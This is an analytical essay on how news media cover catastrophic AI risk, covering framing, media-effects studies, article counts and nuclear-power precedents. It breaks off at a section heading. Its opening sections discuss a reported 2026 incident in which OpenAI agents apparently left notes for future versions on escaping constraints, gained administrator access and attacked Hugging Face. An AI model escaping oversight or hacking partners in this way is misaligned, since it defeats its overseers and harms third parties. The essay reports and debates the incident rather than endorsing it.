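Casey Newton took up the climate comparison in his technology newsletter, Platformer, in July 2026, the week after OpenAI's disclosure. He says at the start of the column, *A big week for AI denialism*, that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Newton had posted on Bluesky about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. The hostile replies surprised him, and he sorted them into three kinds.

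Some people told Newton that the break-in was a marketing stunt by a company that needs investors. He calls this ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models, they hacked one of its partners, and the company didn't notice for several days. He compares the suspicion to the claim that climate scientists are in it for the money. He grants that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that the benefit would outweigh the risk of a model it can't control. An expert quoted by Live Science made a milder, more defensible point, that commercial motives don't make the findings untrue but are a reason to separate the evidence from the marketing.

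Others said that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about. Newton agrees that talk of a model's values and intent can absolve the people who built it, but he replies that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. By his account, nobody programmed the models to attack Hugging Face; they were trained to achieve objectives and are going to ever greater lengths to do so.

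The third group said the models were only imitating hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. Newton thinks this may be partly true but beside the point, because a company whose servers are under attack won't much care where the attacker got the idea. And if stories about dangerous AI can make AI dangerous, that is another reason to worry.

Newton's replies are mostly convincing, but he was answering Bluesky users, whose opinions are poor evidence of what newsrooms do. "Denialism" is also a loaded word, because it covers both people who deny that the break-in happened and people who only doubt that it foreshadows catastrophe. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, the AI critic Gary Marcus had already accused Newton of caricaturing sceptics in an earlier essay, though he conceded that some of that essay was "dead-on".

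### Whose failure was it?

A better argument against Newton than any he received on Bluesky is that describing a company's failure as something its model did can shift blame away from the company.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Kate Klonick (2026) objects to how OpenAI described the attack, though she accepts that it was real and not staged. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test and failed to contain the models, then presented them as so capable that they had fought their way out. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. She fears that legislators who accept this version will require a "kill switch" for overly powerful machines when they should require incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to others.

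Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it." They stress managers' decisions. After an alert on July 5 showed that agents had gained administrator-level access to an internal system, OpenAI applied partial fixes and resumed the tests on July 7. The intrusion into Hugging Face began three days later. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* similarly calls the models "off leash" rather than rogue.

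This argument makes a strong case about blame but gives little reason to think the danger is small. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on careless people as well as capable machines, so a company that restarts a test after such an alert adds to the danger. The remaining disagreement is about control, and a test run with lowered safeguards can't settle it. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that anyone would have been unable to control the agents, while Newton believes that developers don't fully control their most advanced models.

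The argument also makes it harder to measure whether coverage plays down the risk. Klonick's article is about a botched test and sounds calmer than one about rogue AI, yet it calls for stricter oversight of AI companies.

### What would count against this view

Some evidence counts against this case. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a partisan column, complained that the American television anchors Savannah Guthrie, David Muir and Tom Llamas had led with doomsday warnings about AI. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of spending weeks falsely telling the public that software was poised to kill everyone. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, described a "media-driven freakout". Olle Haggstrom, who considers the incident the clearest warning shot so far, wrote in *Going rogue* that the discussion was too vast to summarize,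 and he thought it should be. These writers disagree about the danger, but they agree that the incident and the warnings that followed got a great deal of attention, so it would be hard to argue that the news played down catastrophic AI risk in the late summer of 2026.

The narrower claim that coverage plays down the risk between dramatic events could still be true. It would look doubtful if the subject stayed prominent for months without a new break-in or resignation, if reporters quoted worried experts more often than their share of the field warrants, or if regular news readers put the odds of catastrophe higher than most experts do. If the hazard is small, sparse coverage between events may be accurate.

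## The case that coverage changes little, and the case that it diverts concern from present harms

People's concern about AI may not depend on what they read and watch. Critics who say the news exaggerates catastrophic AI risk and critics who say it plays the risk down both assume that it does. In May 2026 a commencement address went viral because the crowd booed the speaker for calling AI "the next Industrial Revolution". Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributes such hostility to worries about jobs, electricity rates, the environment and the further enrichment of the wealthy, and does not list extinction among them.

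Perhaps, then, the news mostly reflects concern that comes from elsewhere: people's own use of AI, their jobs, data centers planned nearby, distrust of technology companies, and their existing politics. Others argue that coverage has a great deal of influence but does harm, because stories about extinction draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing.

### Concern from other sources

Surveys give some support to the view that coverage changes little. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people's concerns focus on lost jobs, privacy and loss of control. In one international survey, 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, while in an American one only 12% feared catastrophic outcomes. Concern also varies with people's backgrounds. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) cites studies in which older people, people with less formal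 education and political conservatives were more apprehensive about AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) adds that fear of losing work to AI is especially acute where trust in institutions is low, and that political identity affects how people judge new information about AI.

None of this rules out the news as a cause. An electricity bill doesn't mention data centers, so a customer who blames one for a price rise probably heard that explanation elsewhere. Most people who fear losing their jobs to AI haven't lost one that way. The effect of politics isn't fixed either. In a poll that Axios reported in May 2026, more Democrats than Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, which doesn't fit well with the older finding about conservatives.

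### Limited effects and selective exposure

The idea that news coverage changes few minds is older than television news. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign and found that campaign messages mostly reinforced choices people had already made. Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) extended this conclusion to the media in general, and researchers came to call this view *limited effects*.

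Part of the explanation is *selective exposure*, people's tendency to choose news that suits them. Someone who thinks AI is overblown may never open an article about extinction. But selective exposure reduces the number of people who see a story without reducing its effect on those who do. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* found that people avoid unfamiliar outlets, yet those who see their stories are about as open to influence as readers of the established press. People may have avoided ControlAI's little-watched videos in the same way.

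The best recent evidence for limited effects comes from *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran four experiments with Focus Online, a German news site that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users each month. The experiments covered crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, and involved about 15,000 readers in all. Participants browsed a realistic copy of the site's home page, in which the researchers had planted either a true story or a false one with the opposite claim, presented as news or as sponsored content. As soon as a reader clicked or scrolled, the page closed and three questions appeared, about a fact, an attitude and a policy.

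Of the readers who saw the true news story that crime had fallen, 68.5% said afterwards that it had, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false story. The two groups' attitudes and policy preferences hardly differed, and the results were similar on the other three topics.

The attitude question in the crime experiment was how safe people felt walking alone in their neighborhood after dark. That is close to perceived risk, and a false report of a 24% rise in crime had little effect on the answers. However, people can discount a national crime statistic because they know their own streets, and they have no comparable experience of an AI catastrophe. The participants also saw only one story, briefly, whereas complaints about AI coverage concern months of repetition.

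Longer exposure doesn't guarantee an effect either. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They asked whether people had heard about six climate stories, including the Australian wildfires and the youth climate strikes. Having heard about any of them was not associated with a significant change in how serious people thought climate change was. The pandemic could have masked an effect, and many Britons had probably made up their minds about the climate long before, whereas fewer people have settled views about AI.

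One survey points the other way. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, asked 1,000 Americans in August 2023 whether they worried that AI would spread falsehoods in the next presidential election. People who used tools such as ChatGPT were not significantly more or less likely to be concerned, but people who followed AI news more often were more likely to be. Each step up a seven-step scale of frequency was associated with 28% higher odds of concern. This is evidence against the view that concern comes from people's own use of AI, but the survey can't distinguish news making people worried from worried people seeking out news.

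### An experiment with real newsrooms

The same problem affects nearly all research on the news, because outlets write about what already interests their readers. To avoid it, researchers would have to choose at random when articles appear, which editors have little reason to allow.

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, spent nearly five years persuading news outlets to take part in experiments. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The journalists chose the subject and wrote the articles as they normally would. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose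 one of them for the articles to run. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual.

King and colleagues then counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area, not only the articles' specific subject. They repeated the procedure 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. On the first day, the articles raised the number of posts by 19.4%. By the sixth day, the effect had faded to about zero, and about three additional articles had produced 13,166 additional posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume or 10.4% of the week's. The increase was similar among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and users with many or few followers.

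These are large effects for small publications, and bigger outlets may have larger ones. King and colleagues looked at a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, published when little else was happening in that area, and found that discussion rose by more than 300% in a day. That comparison was informal, and the story's timing wasn't random. The experiments also took place in weeks chosen to be quiet, so they don't show how much an article adds when many people are already discussing its subject.

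The results count against the claim that coverage merely reflects public interest, because a random draw set the timing. They count less against the claim that coverage rarely changes what people believe, since people can post about a subject without worrying about it, and some post because an article annoyed them. The balance of opinion in the posts did move by 2.3 percentage points in the direction the articles favored, but King and colleagues note that this could happen without anyone changing their mind, if more people on one side spoke up. AI was not among the 11 policy areas.

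Gary King worked on both this study and the German one, and their results are compatible. News can start a national conversation and teach people facts, but a single story doesn't change their attitudes. If the same is true of AI, reports of a break-in by AI models could make millions of people aware of it, and get many of them arguing, without making them much more afraid.

### The distraction argument

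In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The research it cited included "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" that steers discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds", in a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

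*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, called the harms of AI "real and present" and traced them to the people and corporations that deploy it. It urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

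Others soon made the same argument. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to attend to the "problems of today", and the journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) were still making a version of the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, though they say they take long-term risks seriously too.

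*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI causes today. On this argument, such talk is a distraction because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

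Swoboda and colleagues find most of this poorly supported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment than talk of extinction. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone discussed rogue AI. And frightening the public about your own product is a risky way to avoid regulation. These are good objections, although Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the debate. The other side has interests too. Nick Clegg, who also argued that speculation about the future was crowding out current problems, was at Meta at the time.

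Drawing attention to a risk is a distraction only if the risk deserves less attention than it gets, and the argument tends to skip this question. If advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, some loss of attention to other harms may be worth accepting. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) does address the question. It calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and compares it to an asteroid strike, which governments spend little to prevent because other problems are more pressing. Its argument about distraction therefore depends on its estimate of the risk, and a reader who rejects the estimate has little reason to accept the argument.

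### Is concern a fixed quantity?

The argument also depends on the premise that concern is a fixed quantity, so more of it for one danger means less for another. People who make the argument seldom state this premise, but Richards and colleagues do. They write that "humans and their institutions have finite attention", that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that making extinction a global priority "necessarily" diverts attention and resources from current AI harms.

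Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, think it absurd to suppose that people can't worry about two things at once. This dismissal is too quick, since attention has limits. But even if the total amount of attention were fixed, it wouldn't follow that coverage of extinction diverts concern from present harms. An article about extinction might replace one about a new phone rather than one about biased hiring software.

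Psychologists call a version of this premise the *finite pool of worry*, and the pandemic let them test it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 spread, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Evensen and colleagues found much the same in Britain. The share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%, yet their panel rated climate change about as serious as before. During a lockdown, 55% called it a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% said the reverse. However, earlier studies found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about the climate, so the question remains open.

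The premise therefore seems more plausible for attention than for worry. It is true of salience by definition, because salience is a ranking. It may also hold inside institutions, since a reporter who spends a month covering AI extinction risk can't spend that month on facial recognition, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings.

The rival hypothesis is that worry about one danger increases concern about others, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) calls *affect generalization*. Sisco and colleagues' results give it some support, since worry about the pandemic and worry about the climate tended to rise together. Worry seems even more likely to spread between two harms from AI, because they involve the same technology and often the same companies. Someone who reads that a developer lost control of its models may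 also trust that developer less with their medical records.

Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics and funding for organizations working on present harms held steady or grew after talk of extinction took off in 2023. This is weak evidence that concern about extinction spills over to present harms, because ChatGPT was increasing interest in AI generally at the time. A better test is an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, in which reading about extinction did not reduce people's concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is evidence against distraction in individual readers, but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Critics such as Gebru were mostly worried about the effects on those three.

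### Where the four views part

Someone can hold more than one of these views, since coverage could exaggerate the danger and still change few minds. The views differ on four points, and each needs its own evidence. Content analysis, the systematic coding of many news items, can show what coverage contains. Experiments and polls can help show whether it changes minds, and the record of laws and company decisions can help show whether it influences the people in charge. Whether coverage follows the danger is the hardest point to settle, because that requires a measure of the danger that doesn't come from the news.

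| Disputed point | Coverage exaggerates | Coverage plays down | Coverage changes little | Coverage diverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Too many alarming, poorly examined warnings | Too little about catastrophe, except after an incident | Mostly what audiences already care about | Too much about extinction, too little about present harms |
| Whether it changes minds | Yes, by frightening people | Yes, by leaving them too calm | Rarely | Yes, by moving concern from one harm to another |
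| Whether it moves decision makers | Yes, towards needless restrictions | Yes, by letting them delay | Little, because they respond to other pressures | Yes, towards rules for hypothetical systems |
| Whether it follows the danger | No, it runs ahead | No, it lags behind | No, it follows the audience | No, it favors speculative dangers over documented ones |

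## How much AI news is about catastrophe, and whose voices it carries

The rival views differ first on what the news contains, and researchers can settle at least part of that by counting stories. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10% of all stories from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI, against about 2% for climate change. How many of those AI stories concerned extinction or loss of control is harder to establish, because most studies of AI news focus more on its topics or tone than on the dangers it describes.

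### Where catastrophe ranks

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 42,853 English-language articles from national news outlets in 27 countries. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024, and each contained at least one of 41 AI-related terms. Most of the articles that met these criteria are missing from the sample because paywalls and dead links made them impossible to retrieve.

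GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, then picked out the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk from AI and summarized each harm or risk. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, and the model sorted the rest. An article could count in several categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
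| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles that reported harms, while economic risks appeared in about a quarter. Among all 42,853 articles about AI, about 2.8% mentioned existential risks.

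The count is rough. A single sentence about extinction was enough to put a long article in the existential category, which makes the subject look more prominent than it was. But a story about a chatbot explaining how to build a biological weapon was counted under content safety, although such a weapon could kill a great many people. The model also made mistakes. Its agreement with the human coders, on a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was a mediocre 0.60 across all the categories. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases the humans found. Errors of this size could move the existential figure by several points, but it is unlikely that the press was preoccupied with extinction and the count missed it.

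The share of articles that mentioned existential risks varied modestly by region. It was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lower still in Africa. It varied about as much by political leaning, from 9.1% in right-leaning outlets to 6.8% in left-leaning ones. The share reached 23.1% in right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample contained very few articles from them.

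*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, looks more closely at six countries. It covers the same months and uses the same news database, so it is not an independent check, but its sorting was more reliable, with an agreement score of 0.90. Of the 12,385 articles that reported harms, those from the United States and South Africa most often described socioeconomic and environmental damage. Those from Britain, India, Australia and Israel most often described malicious use, such as fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks.

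A category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20% of the American articles. It includes systems that pursue their own goals as well as systems that are merely unreliable or hard to explain, so the 20% is not the share of coverage about rogue AI. The use of AI to build weapons falls under a different category, malicious use. Catastrophic risk is therefore spread over at least two categories and has no separate figure.

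The American articles also show that a category's name can reveal little about the stories in it. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of the harm stories from right-leaning outlets, the highest share of any political group, but some of these stories were complaints that the government would use AI to suppress conservative opinion. Within the safety category, Allaham and colleagues quote right-leaning outlets on the annihilation of humankind and a left-leaning one on how easily users can get around ChatGPT's "crude guardrails". Because the researchers selected them, these quotations illustrate the slight rightward tilt in the 27-country figures but add little evidence for it.

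### Gloomy, but mostly about other things

Coverage can be negative without being about catastrophe. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of the North American stories were more often about skepticism, greed and exploitation, and less often about progress or cooperation. Negative stories made up 33.1% of the North American coverage, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

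This is weaker support than it seems for critics who accuse the American press of spreading panic, because North American newspapers are negative in general and were somewhat less so about AI. Piper and Pearman also examined articles that turned up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI, and 40.8% of the North American ones were negative. Once the analysis accounted for this negative tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

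A cautionary moral also doesn't have to concern extinction. The words counted as cautionary include "privacy", "fairness" and "accountability", so a story about biased hiring software would qualify. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three leading American dailies, more directly addresses how much AI news is about catastrophe. It found that coverage was cautious in tone and emphasized everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures.

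Counts like these can miss fear that enters a story through comparisons. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that all three newspapers it studied commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. An article about export rules that mentions the atomic bomb in passing would probably be counted under export rules, although readers may mainly remember the bomb.

### Who gets to speak

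Before ChatGPT, critics of AI news usually complained that companies dominated it. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) found that nearly 60% of articles in British outlets centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, and left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. That split may not have lasted, since a later study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins found no strong polarization.

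Other early work found a similar emphasis on business. Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concluded that most had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nguyen and Hekman's *The News Framing of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was among the few studies that looked explicitly at risks. Piper and Pearman list it among studies in which journalists tended to treat ethical questions as practical or procedural problems and seldom as moral ones. But Fast and Horvitz, who analysed 30 years of the *New York Times*, found growing concern about loss of control of AI alongside growing hope for health care, according to Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans's *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026).

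Industry sources still seem to make coverage more positive. *Disappointment or hype?* found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that human coders rated 47% of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies as positive and 32% as neutral.

The heads of a few companies get most of the attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), the media-monitoring firm Carma's summary of 12,000 articles from 2025, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk 27%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic received 4%, and his company received 4% of the coverage of AI companies, against OpenAI's 22%. A leader can appear in an article without being quoted, and Musk is famous for many other reasons. Still, Anthropic presents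 itself as the company that worries most about safety, so if warnings were a good way to win coverage, it should have done better in 2025.

None of these studies counts how often reporters quoted people who fear a catastrophe and how often they quoted people who don't. Weiss-Blatt's claim that a small network supplies many of the warnings in the news therefore remains untested. So does the opposite complaint that reporters ignore worried experts.

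### News and comments in South Korea

Kim and Jung (2025) apply the social amplification framework directly to AI news in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*. They collected 56,468 articles that mentioned "generative AI" on Naver, South Korea's largest news portal, from January 2023 to June 2024. They also collected 68,393 comments, up to ten from each article, chosen by likes minus dislikes.

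They split the articles into about 1.8 million sentences and used a topic model, software that groups texts with similar meanings, to sort these and the comments. Business, products and shares accounted for all six of the largest news topics:

- companies adopting generative AI
- AI and robots
- new business models
- the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix
- changes in the stock market
- stock investment

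Kim and Jung describe the comments as more negative, pointing to topics such as game regulation, cryptocurrency losses and fake news.

This is decent evidence that Korean coverage of generative AI was largely business news, but the six topics together contain only about 12% of the sentences. Discussion of danger could be scattered through the other 88%.

The finding about the comments is weaker because Kim and Jung inferred whether comments were positive or negative from their topics, without measuring the sentiment of any comment. The largest topic was short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall. Small investors who resent short sellers may be furious without being worried about AI. Some comments did express worry about AI. One predicted a world like the film *Terminator*, with humans as servants, but the topic model assigned it to the topic of cryptocurrencies and damages.

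Kim and Jung then compared the language of each topic with descriptions of 22 risks taken from earlier research. The news came closest to cybersecurity (a similarity of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match), followed by misuse. The comments came closest to misuse and industry disruption, and the labour market also ranked higher in them than in the news. Similar language does not necessarily show alarm, because an article announcing that a company had solved its cybersecurity problem would also resemble the description of that risk. Human extinction was not among the 22 risks, so the comparison could not have detected much concern about it.

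Kim and Jung conclude that the news amplified some risks but had limited influence on the public. They acknowledge, however, that they had no fully objective measure of amplification. To show that coverage raised perceived risk, they would have needed to know how dangerous people thought AI was before reading the articles, and how those beliefs changed compared with those of people who hadn't read them. Comments can't provide this because they come from people who chose to read an article and reply to it, and other readers' likes determined which comments entered the sample. The study does show that commenters had their own preoccupations, which is some evidence against the idea that audiences simply repeat what they read in the news. Threat may matter more to audiences on other platforms. Kim and Jung cite Schwarz's analysis of 501 YouTube videos, in which those stressing AI's threat to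 society were more likely to attract views and comments.

### A share of what?

Someone could make AI danger look common or rare in the news largely by choosing the search terms. A search for "AI risk" returns articles that already mention risk, so the share about catastrophe will be high. A search for "AI" also returns phone reviews and company earnings, which lower the share. Kim and Jung's search for "generative AI" was bound to find a lot of business news, and the Danish study's search deliberately targeted it.

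Even a search for "AI" returns many irrelevant articles. Piper and Pearman's first search returned 48,201 articles, including some about Air India, and fewer than one in five were mainly about AI. If 400 of those articles had discussed extinction, and all 400 were mainly about AI, they would have made up 0.8% of the total before the researchers removed the irrelevant articles and 4.5% afterwards.

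Anthis and colleagues searched even more broadly, with terms such as "big data", "bot" and "autonomous vehicle", and collected 371,312 newspaper articles. To keep the analysis focused on AI, they used only the text within two sentences of a search term, on average 84 words out of 789. When they used whole articles instead, fewer of the topics they found were specific to AI.

A share can also fall while the number of stories rises. In an example with invented numbers, a newspaper publishes 20,000 articles a year and greatly expands its coverage of AI.

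| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Articles about AI catastrophe | 50 | 120 |
| Catastrophe as a share of AI articles | 5% | 3% |
| Catastrophe as a share of all articles | 0.25% | 0.6% |

The paper more than doubled its coverage of AI catastrophe, even though the subject became a smaller part of its AI coverage. Which figure matters depends on the reader. Someone who reads 2,000 of the paper's articles a year, chosen at random, would see about five on catastrophe in the first year and 12 in the second. Someone who reads 100 articles a year, all about AI, would see five in the first year and three in the second. Agenda setting concerns how much attention an issue gets compared with other issues, so the rising number is the better guide for the general public. The falling share is more informative about how people who follow AI closely see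 the technology.

Coverage of AI incidents has followed a similar pattern. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers news reports of harms and near harms, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's work, describes the share as stable while the number rises. Most of these incidents are far from catastrophic. Recent entries include shopping scams that use fake influencers and the accidental deletion of a law professor's lecture notes.

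### Which view the counts favor

Article counts weigh most heavily against the claim that coverage of extinction crowds out coverage of present harms. In the 27-country study, articles mentioning societal harms outnumbered those mentioning existential ones seven to one. Extinction stories did not dominate coverage, though they may still have displaced some others.

The counts also weaken the broad claim that coverage exaggerates catastrophic AI risk. About 1,180 articles in that study mentioned existential risk, or roughly seven per outlet in almost three years. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, so the true number may be nearer 28 per outlet, which is still less than one a month. A narrower version of the claim could still be true, because those few articles may have been credulous and may have led the front page, and the counts don't measure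 either.

These low numbers better fit the view that coverage plays down the risk, but they don't prove it, because one AI article in 36 might be plenty if the hazard is small. The view that the news mostly follows its audience's existing concerns also fits the evidence, since jobs and privacy are prominent both in the articles and in surveys of public worries, but we would see the same match if the news had caused those worries.

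All of this coverage predates the Hugging Face incident. The 27-country sample ends in October 2024, and the 2026 studies of AI news described here measured tone, morals or incidents, not the share of articles about extinction. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to coverage in the first two years after ChatGPT but a poor one for the summer of 2026.

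## What coverage of nuclear power, modified food and epidemics did to public concern

Older scares about nuclear power, genetically modified food and epidemics offer better evidence of how news affects its readers than counts of AI articles, which measure only coverage. Researchers have polls from before and after these scares, records of what people searched for, and in one case attitudes measured before, during and after a burst of alarming news. The scares are useful precedents for AI, though none is a close match.

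### Does more coverage mean more opposition?

In the early 1980s the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that heavy coverage of a disputed technology turns the public against it, even when the coverage is balanced or favorable. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes his claim that opposition "rises and falls with the volume of reporting".

Mazur's explanation is that people who see experts disagree about a reactor prefer to do without it, and that a carefully balanced article shows the disagreement just as well as a hostile one. During the American disputes over adding fluoride to drinking water in the 1950s and 1960s, people who had heard arguments on both sides were more likely to oppose the practice than people who had heard neither. Austria's government later tried to calm a controversy over nuclear power by staging public debates between scientists with opposing views.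 The public grew more skeptical, and a national referendum ended the country's nuclear program.

Mazur tested the idea by counting the articles on nuclear power listed each year in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines. He compared the counts with national polls, protests and legal challenges to new plants.

| Period | Coverage | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Fell, as attention moved to civil rights | Fell |
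| 1968–1970 | Rose with local disputes over plant sites | Peaked in 1970 |
| 1974–1976 | Rose, with much publicity for a California referendum | Activism rose |
| Spring 1979 | Rose enormously after the Three Mile Island accident | Rose sharply |
| Summer 1979 | Diminished | Subsided within two months |
| October–November 1979 | Rose with the final report of the official inquiry | Rose slightly |

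In the last row, opposition rose even though the news was a report about an old accident. But the report criticized the industry and its regulator, so people may have reacted to its findings rather than to the number of articles. In Mazur's account, the process starts with wider national worries, not with reporters. Those worries bring protesters support, protests attract reporters, and the coverage then raises opposition among everyone else.

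*Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* (Gutteling, 2005) reports that other researchers cited the hypothesis for two decades without testing it directly. Mazur had often measured public reaction indirectly, such as by the size of demonstrations. Gutteling compared the content of biotechnology coverage with public reactions to it, and the data did not support the hypothesis.

The idea that more coverage raises concern doesn't fit fear of nuclear war well either. In the 1980s, a very popular television film, *The Day After*, and the theory of nuclear winter brought the subject to a mass audience. But Powell notes in a University of Chicago thesis that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already declining when the film appeared.

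The volume hypothesis therefore does not hold in general. A weaker version is still plausible, in which heavy coverage of an ongoing dispute soon after a scare raises opposition for as long as the coverage lasts.

### Two meltdowns, two frames

In 1966 a blockage in the cooling system caused part of the core of the Fermi reactor near Detroit to melt. No radioactivity escaped. The accident received little publicity, although a University of Michigan study had estimated that a complete breach at a larger plant might kill as many as 60,000 people in the worst weather. The Three Mile Island accident 13 years later also did no detectable harm to anyone's health, but it became a national symbol of disaster.

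The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani offered an explanation in 1989, after tracing how television news, newsmagazines, cartoons and opinion columns had framed nuclear power since 1945. In the 1950s and 1960s, journalists presented it almost entirely as progress. Within that frame, a meltdown that hurt nobody was a setback on the way to cheap electricity. By 1979, journalists had other frames available. The *public accountability* frame describes companies that put profit before safety and answer to nobody, and the *runaway technology* frame describes people who have released something they can no longer control. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* recounts how these two frames came to dominate with Three Mile Island, and how the mood began to reverse only in 2001.

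Commentators could apply either frame to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which actually killed people. Defenders of American reactors argued that it was a Soviet failure that showed little about plants in the United States.

Gamson and Modigliani treated news and public opinion as two systems that develop side by side, and did not claim that frames simply cause opinions. They pointed out that support for nuclear power had been falling before Three Mile Island and recovered somewhat once the burst of publicity ended, so the accident alone can't explain the decline.

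The Fermi accident is also an example of dampening, but public discussion grew nearly a decade later, when the book *We Almost Lost Detroit* appeared. Something similar happened with a 1964 government study, which found that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people. The Atomic Energy Commission didn't publish the finding and sent Congress a short letter instead. Critics who learned of this saw it as an attempt to hide the facts, and the episode damaged the reputation of the commission and of the agency that replaced it. Withholding the estimate may have reduced concern in the 1960s but increased distrust in the following decade.

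The same two frames appear in the dispute over whether OpenAI's models "went rogue" or the company botched a test. In coverage of nuclear power, both frames made the public less willing to trust the industry, which suggests that they need not weaken each other.

### What experts thought and whom reporters quoted

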